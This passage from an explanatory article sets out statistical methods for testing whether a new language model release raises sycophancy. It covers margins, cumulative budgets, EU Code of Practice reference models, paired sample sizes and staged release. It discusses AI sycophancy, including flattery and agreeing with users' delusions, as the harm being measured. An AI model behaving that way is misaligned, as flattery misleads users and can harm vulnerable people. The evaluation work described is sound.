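A model developer could likewise allow sycophancy to rise by a total of, say, 2 points above a chosen reference model. An update with large benefits could use most of that allowance, and one that reduced sycophancy would restore some of it. The exception for urgent fixes is worth copying too, because a small increase in sycophancy shouldn't stop a developer from fixing a dangerous fault.

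Failed requests drop out of the reliability budget's count after four weeks, but a rise in sycophancy continues until someone reverses it. If the developer renewed a 2-point budget every year, the sycophancy rate could go from 4 to 14 percent in five years. Google's budget prevents this because the 99.9 percent target stays the same. The developer's budget also needs a fixed starting point, so it is much the same as a permanent reference with a wider margin.

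The developer should compare the candidate directly with the starting model to find out how much of the budget is left. Adding up the rises measured at ten releases, each on fresh prompts, would also accumulate their errors. If each measurement had a standard error of 0.228 point, the total would have a standard error of about 0.72 point.

The developer could also shrink the margin with each release. If it starts at 1 point and halves every time, the total rise stays below 2 points, but by the tenth release the margin is about 0.002 points, or a tenth of one response in 5,000 prompts. Shrinking the margin by 10 percent each time keeps it testable for longer but allows a total rise of up to 10 points. Either way, the later limits have little to do with harm, since a sycophantic response is no worse in the tenth release than in the first. The developer would also be tempted to bundle many changes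 into a few large releases, which would make it harder to find the cause of a regression.

The table shows the highest rate each rule would allow in two sequences of ten releases, ignoring measurement error. In the first sequence, the rate rises by 0.9 percentage points with every update. In the second, it falls from 4 percent to 2 percent with the first update, then rises by 0.9 percentage points with each later one.

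| Rule | Steady rises from 4.0 percent | Improvement to 2.0 percent, then rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point above the current model | 13.0 percent | 10.1 percent |
| 1 point above the original model | 4.9 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 1 point above the best model so far | 4.9 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Total budget of 2 points above the original | 5.8 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Margin against the current model, halved at each release | 4.9 percent | 2.0 percent |

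Comparing with the current model is still useful, because a candidate could be well within a total budget yet much worse than the model people are using. The developer can require a candidate to pass both tests. Suppose that two releases before the invented update, the model was sycophantic on 150 of the 5,000 prompts, or 3.0 percent, and that it and the candidate received different verdicts on 200 prompts. The candidate is 1.6 points worse than that older model, with an upper bound of about 2.07 points. It passes a 1-point margin against the current model, but its upper bound against the older model is slightly over a total budget of 2 points, so the developer would hold it back.

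### The European code's safe reference models

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains European Union rules for choosing a reference model, though they were written for much more serious risks than everyday flattery. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter.

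The chapter covers systemic risks from the most advanced models. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The chapter lists a tendency to hallucinate only as a possible source of such risks, and it sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give undeserved praise.

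Appendix 2 lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For example, the company doesn't need independent external evaluations of that model for the risk in question. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

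To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different risk scenario. Its scores on all relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error." (Higher scores here mean a more capable and so potentially more dangerous model.) The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It must also know of no other difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to materially increase the risk. When judging the scores and other differences, it must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin."

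Appendix 2 gives no numbers for these terms, though they would greatly affect the result. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference and the company compares them on 20 independent benchmarks. With no allowance for error, the chance that the new model scores higher on none of them is about one in a million. An allowance of one standard error on each benchmark raises that chance to 3 percent, and two standard errors raise it to 63 percent. But if the company uses its own measurement error as the allowance, a less precise evaluation makes it easier to pass, as under the no-detected-harm rule. The required safety margin should counter this, because it should widen as uncertainty grows, but the company decides how wide to make it.

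Fixing one number for every test would be a problem because a difference that is trivial on a general knowledge test might be serious on a test of biological weapons expertise, and because benchmarks soon go out of date. The code could still have required each company to state its own numbers before testing. Instead, it requires companies to justify using the exemption in a report to the EU's AI Office. A company generally doesn't have to publish a summary of that report if its model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, so outsiders may never learn what difference the company considered negligible.

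Appendix 2 deals better with the accumulation of small losses. A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. A model that relied on the exemption has skipped part of that assessment, so it can't serve as the reference for the next one. This prevents a chain of models, each exempted because it resembled the one before. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

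The company can still choose among eligible models, and it has an incentive to pick the one with the highest scores. Appendix 2 also doesn't stop risk from rising between fully assessed models. Each must meet the company's own criteria for acceptable risk, which set a maximum level of risk but don't limit the change from one model to the next.

If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. Developers could adopt a similar rule for sycophancy. If a reference turned out to be worse than they thought, they would retest the models they had approved by comparing them with it.

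The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules, including by recalling models, began on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs who led the drafting had called for regular reviews of the chapter, such as every two years, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply. That guidance could supply the missing numbers without a change to the code.

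## What a margin costs to test

The number of prompts a developer needs rises steeply as the margin shrinks. If the invented update had not changed the sycophancy rate, the developer would need about 1,600 prompts to have a good chance of passing it under a 1-point margin, and about 161,000 under the 0.1-point margin from the harm calculation. This tempts developers to choose a margin based on how many prompts they can run.

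### From the discordance rate to the number of prompts

Score each prompt 1 if only the candidate's response is sycophantic, −1 if only the current model's is, and 0 if the two verdicts match. The average score is the rise in the rate. If the models are equally sycophantic, the scores of 1 and −1 balance, and the variance of the scores equals the discordance rate, d. (A real rise lowers the variance by the square of the rise, which hardly matters at these rates.) With n prompts,

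standard error = √(d / n)

For the invented update this is √(0.026 / 5,000), or 0.228 point.

To pass the non-inferiority test, the observed rise must be at least 1.6449 standard errors below the margin. But the observed rise also varies around the true one, and 80 percent of the time it is no more than 0.8416 standard errors above it. A developer that wants a candidate to pass 80 percent of the time therefore needs a gap of 2.4865 standard errors between the true rise, r, and the margin, m. Solving for n gives

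n = 6.18 × d / (m − r)²

where 6.18 is the square of 2.4865, and a margin of 1 point enters as 0.01.

| Margin (points) | True rise (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6,400 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 161,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 10,000 |

Because the formula squares the gap, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed when the candidate's true rate hasn't changed. The number grows even more when the candidate is slightly worse. If the true rise is 0.4 point, cutting the margin from 1 point to half a point shrinks the gap from 0.6 to 0.1 point, and the developer needs 161,000 prompts instead of about 4,500.

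The last row of the table shows that 5,000 prompts were too few to test the invented update reliably. If its true rise is 0.6 points, it had only a 54 percent chance of passing under a 1-point margin.

An erratic grader also increases the number of prompts needed. If the grader reversed 1 percent of its verdicts at random, the discordance rate would rise from 2.6 to about 4.5 percent, and the test in the first row would need about 2,800 prompts instead of 1,600.

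### Ignoring the pairing

A developer can run both models on the same prompts and still analyze the results as if they came from separate sets. The standard error is then

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 5,000 + 0.046 × 0.954 / 5,000) = 0.406 point

which gives the upper bound of 1.27 points mentioned in the first section, instead of 0.98. Under a 1-point margin the verdict changes from "release" to "hold," although every response and every verdict is the same. Without the pairing, the developer would need about 13,900 prompts to bring the bound below 1 point.

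*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired analysis typically needed 2.15 times fewer questions. The paper also describes an easy mistake that leads to using too few questions. In its example, two models score 65 and 60 percent, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. Two common calculators and a textbook formula, all meant for separate samples, give 736 questions per model. Multiplying that by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing gives 515, but the right number is 1,028. The shortcut includes the chance variation in only one model's score, while the difference between the scores contains variation from both.

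The formula also assumes that prompts are independent. Kotawala looked at nine pairs of neighboring models near the top of another leaderboard, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the score gaps were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. The number rose to six after Kotawala allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject.

A developer that writes 500 scenarios and rewords each one ten ways has the same problem. If scores for rewordings of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as the formula implies. The upper bound for the hypothetical update would then be about 1.23 points, so a developer using a 1-point margin would hold back the update.

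### Evidence from compressed models

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, and then announce that its quality has barely changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined the evidence for such announcements by collecting 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

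The median discordance rate was 12 percent, but the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, because new errors and repaired errors mostly canceled each other out. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet in 128 of those the models answered different questions correctly. About 1,200 of the 1,707 comparisons could show neither that the models were equivalent within 2 points nor that they differed.

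Singh used the observed discordance rates to calculate how many questions an evaluation needs. The table gives the results for selected benchmarks, assuming that compression makes no true difference. The last column contains a correction explained below.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin | 2-point margin, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4 percent | 231 | 519 | 2,076 | 720 |
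| GPQA | 4.8 percent | 333 | 749 | 2,993 | 1,040 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3 percent | 368 | 827 | 3,305 | 1,150 |
| MMLU | 14.0 percent | 962 | 2,164 | 8,656 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0 percent | 825 | 1,855 | 7,420 | 2,570 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions, because compressed models and their originals disagree on fewer of its questions. An analysis that ignored the pairing would need more than 7,000 questions at a 2-point margin in every row.

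Singh's formula is the one above with a true rise of zero, which is correct for a non-inferiority test. But Singh applies it to equivalence tests, which a model can fail by looking too much worse or too much better. To pass 80 percent of the time, a model with no true difference can have only a 10 percent chance of failing on each side. This replaces 0.8416 with 1.2816 and raises the multiplier from 6.18 to 8.56, so an equivalence test needs about 39 percent more questions than Singh's tables give. With the number of questions in those tables, the model would pass only about 60 percent of the time.

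Singh remarks that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more questions than certifying equivalence. The correction reverses this, because it raises the multiplier for equivalence from 6.18 to 8.56, while the multiplier for detection is about 7.85. A developer that cares only whether sycophancy has risen can use the tables without the correction, though it should measure the discordance rate on its own models and prompts.

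### Sixteen claims without a margin

Singh then audited published claims that compression had not hurt a model, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Of 17 candidates, 16 met the criteria Singh had registered in advance. None of the 16 included a declared margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible," and the other six cited a measured number. None came with the question-by-question results that an outsider would need to rerun the paired test on the same tasks.

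Five of the claims reported too little for Singh to assess their sample sizes. Ten of the other 11 rested on evaluations that were large enough for a 2-point margin but lacked a stated standard. The remaining one had 1,838 questions and needed 2,010, but Singh had to estimate the discordance rate behind that requirement from similar models. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field.

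Singh's count of claims with inadequate samples depended heavily on the choice of margin. Singh first used each source's reported loss as its margin and published a count of four. Ten days later, Singh withdrew that analysis, reasoning that a measured loss isn't a decision about what loss is acceptable. Singh then returned to the 2-point margin registered in advance, and the count fell to one.

In a separate experiment, Singh compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks. Both methods use sample text to adjust the compressed model. Singh drew that text with five random seeds and gave both methods the same text for each seed. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, which method did better depended on the seed.

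Three of those five reversals occurred on a test of 1,000 math questions, which was too small to measure the average gap between the methods well. On the other benchmark, with 14,042 questions, the seed affected accuracy 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as the choice of questions did. The sample-size formula therefore applies only to one finished candidate. Testing a claim about a training method also requires repeated training runs.

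Testing more prompts doesn't protect against a change in scoring. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, with no change in the model's output.

### Whether the budget may set the margin

Developers can reasonably argue for choosing a margin they can test. If the margin is far too small for the evaluation, harmless candidates will usually fail and users will wait longer for improvements. Similarly, the FDA keeps the usual margin for heart drugs partly because a stricter one would make trials too large.

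Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, turn the argument into a procedure. They test whether two whole distributions are practically the same, and set the margin at the smallest difference their test can detect with a chosen probability. This makes some sense for their problem because few people could say how large a difference matters on the abstract scale they use, whereas a rise in sycophancy is much easier to interpret.

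Their approach would give the invented update a margin of 2.4865 × 0.228, or 0.57 points, and the developer would hold the candidate. With only 500 prompts and the same proportions of new and repaired failures, the margin would be about 1.8 points and the candidate would just pass, so a developer could get a worse model approved by testing it less.

Sample size also influenced the choice of margin in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), which compared math questions written by language models with official questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Two language models graded all the questions on 24 criteria. The study counted a difference as negligible if it was below 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a trivial effect. It rejected a bound of 0.1 partly because that would need "impractically large samples." Between 9 and 12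 of the 24 criteria met the 0.2 bound, depending on the grader and the method of analysis.

The stricter bound was less impractical than An suggests. If the bound is in standard deviations of the paired differences, a single equivalence test at 0.1 needs about 860 matched questions, and An had 966 for one grader and 986 for the other. Each criterion had to pass three such tests, which would take at most about 1,210 questions. The official bank has 1,071 multiple-choice questions, which is at most about 140 too few.

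*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, used a margin of 2 points, which it describes as the smallest its paired comparisons could support. It advises anyone for whom errors have serious consequences to use a smaller margin. That would require more data than the audit collected.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks, which the researchers disclose they chose after seeing the data. For two model sizes, the p-value corrected for multiple tests was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit. A slightly wider margin would have brought both below it, so a margin chosen at that stage deserves little trust even when the researchers disclose the choice.

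*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin in advance and basing it on something substantive, such as a service agreement. Zhang and Yang apply a similar standard to their own results, calling a result inconclusive, rather than reporting no effect, when their data could rule out only effects larger than any defensible margin.

The better way to handle a tight budget is to run as many prompts as the budget allows, then calculate the smallest margin that number of prompts can test. If that margin is wider than the rise the developer considers acceptable, the developer should say that it can't show the candidate to be acceptable. The European Medicines Agency asks drug companies for the same admission.

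A sample size that is impractical in medicine, where a larger trial needs more patients, may be practical for testing a language model. If generating and grading a pair of responses cost 5 cents, 161,000 prompts would cost about $8,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Human grading at $2 a prompt would cost $322,000.

### Labeling only the disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to reduce the amount of human grading. When two models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so people need to label only a sample of the cases where the answers differ. If the models disagree on less than 1 percent of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by 1 point, and nobody needs to label anything.

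Balachandran tested the method mostly on simple classifiers, along with some small language models that sorted text into categories. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56 percent of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Where the models disagreed on more than 1 percent of inputs, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labeled inputs whether or not the models agreed. The method also lets a developer check the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

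In principle, people would grade 130 prompts instead of 5,000 for the invented update, or about 4,200 instead of 161,000 with a 0.1-point margin. But two chatbots almost never write identical replies, so the developer can't tell on which prompts they differ in flattery without grading both replies. Balachandran's guarantee also excludes open-ended text scored by a judge.

The developer could have an automated grader mark every response and ask people to check only the prompts where the verdicts differ. That would miss any case where the grader overlooked new flattery by the candidate and marked both responses as fine. Checking a random sample of the matching verdicts would help, but the sample would have to be large. If people checked 300 of them and found no hidden differences, the true share could still be as high as 1 percent, as large as the margin.

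### Prompts that provoke the behavior

A developer can also use prompts that are more likely to reveal a difference. The harm calculation gave a margin of 0.001 point for agreeing with delusions, which is equivalent to 10 points on messages from users with signs of psychosis or mania, who send about 1 in 10,000 messages. If the two models receive different verdicts on 20 percent of those messages and never differ elsewhere, testing the margin would take about 1.2 million prompts from ordinary traffic, or about 125 from messages of that kind. Both tests would contain about 25 disagreements, and the other prompts in the larger test would add almost no information.

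This works because the developer sets a separate margin for a group it can identify. It is less helpful for estimating the average rate in ordinary use, since a change on difficult prompts may not carry over to easy ones. To estimate that average, the developer can instead draw extra prompts from topics where flattery is common and then weight each topic by its actual share of traffic.

Suppose a tenth of the traffic has a discordance rate of 17 percent and the rest has a rate of 1 percent, which gives the same 2.6 percent overall. With the best allocation, which draws about 31 percent of the test prompts from the first group, the developer needs about a third fewer prompts than with a simple random sample. A 0.1-point margin would still require more than 100,000 prompts.

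### Staged release

Real traffic can supply far more prompts than a test set. In the invented service, the developer could give the candidate to 1 percent of users, who would receive a million responses a day. Because each model would serve different users, the developer would lose the benefit of pairing and need about 475,000 responses from each model to test a 0.1-point margin. It would need more if each user contributed many similar conversations.

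Staged release limits the harm while the developer collects evidence. By the earlier guess, a 0.6-point rise causes six extra serious harms a day at full scale, but only about one every 17 days if 1 percent of users get the candidate model. Those users still bear a risk that the developer hasn't shown to be acceptable. The developer should also measure sycophancy directly, because users' approval misled OpenAI in April 2025.

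Shadow testing avoids that risk. Both models answer the same real requests, but users see only the current model's replies. The comparison stays paired, so the developer again needs about 161,000 prompts. However, shadow testing can't show how conversations would develop if users replied to the candidate, and some of the worst effects of flattery may build up over many turns.

### Keeping the current model

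When none of these methods can test the margin, the developer can keep the current model, which is the default in the procedure Zhang and colleagues recommend. A developer that repairs a rejected candidate has to test it on new data or plan for repeated attempts in advance. Otherwise, the developer could keep adjusting the model until it passed by chance.

Keeping the current model has drawbacks too, especially if the candidate fixes something dangerous. In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee describe a release procedure that allows the decision to be escalated, as well as release or block. For an untestable margin, escalation could mean asking people outside the development team to weigh the known benefits against the remaining uncertainty. Han and colleagues also found that the choice of grader could matter much more than the choice of statistical test. Different paired tests agreed in 95 of 96 comparisons,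 but 11 of 12 graders led to a block for one pair of models and none did for another.

People who make such a decision need to know how large the rise could be. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the upper bound instead of a verdict at a margin nobody can justify. For the invented update, the bound of 0.98 points means nearly ten extra serious harms a day under the earlier guess, and a reader with a different guess can redo the calculation.

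Koobs and Koning cite critics who object that a margin taken from the data is guaranteed to pass, and that an identical repeat of the experiment would confirm it only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is more useful for decisions than a pass or fail. That is true for someone who weighs the harm independently, but a developer that wants to release its model can call almost any bound acceptable after seeing it. The bound should therefore accompany a margin chosen in advance rather than replace it.

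A developer should also check before testing that a good candidate could pass. No update passed in Zhang and colleagues' digit recognition tests, which used a very cautious bound that makes no assumption about how much the old and new models agree. With so few examples of each digit, that bound added about 41 points of uncertainty at a 5 percent error level. Even with a tolerated loss of 3 points, a new model had to beat the old one by about 38 points on every digit. This was impossible because the old model was already right about 95 percent of the time.
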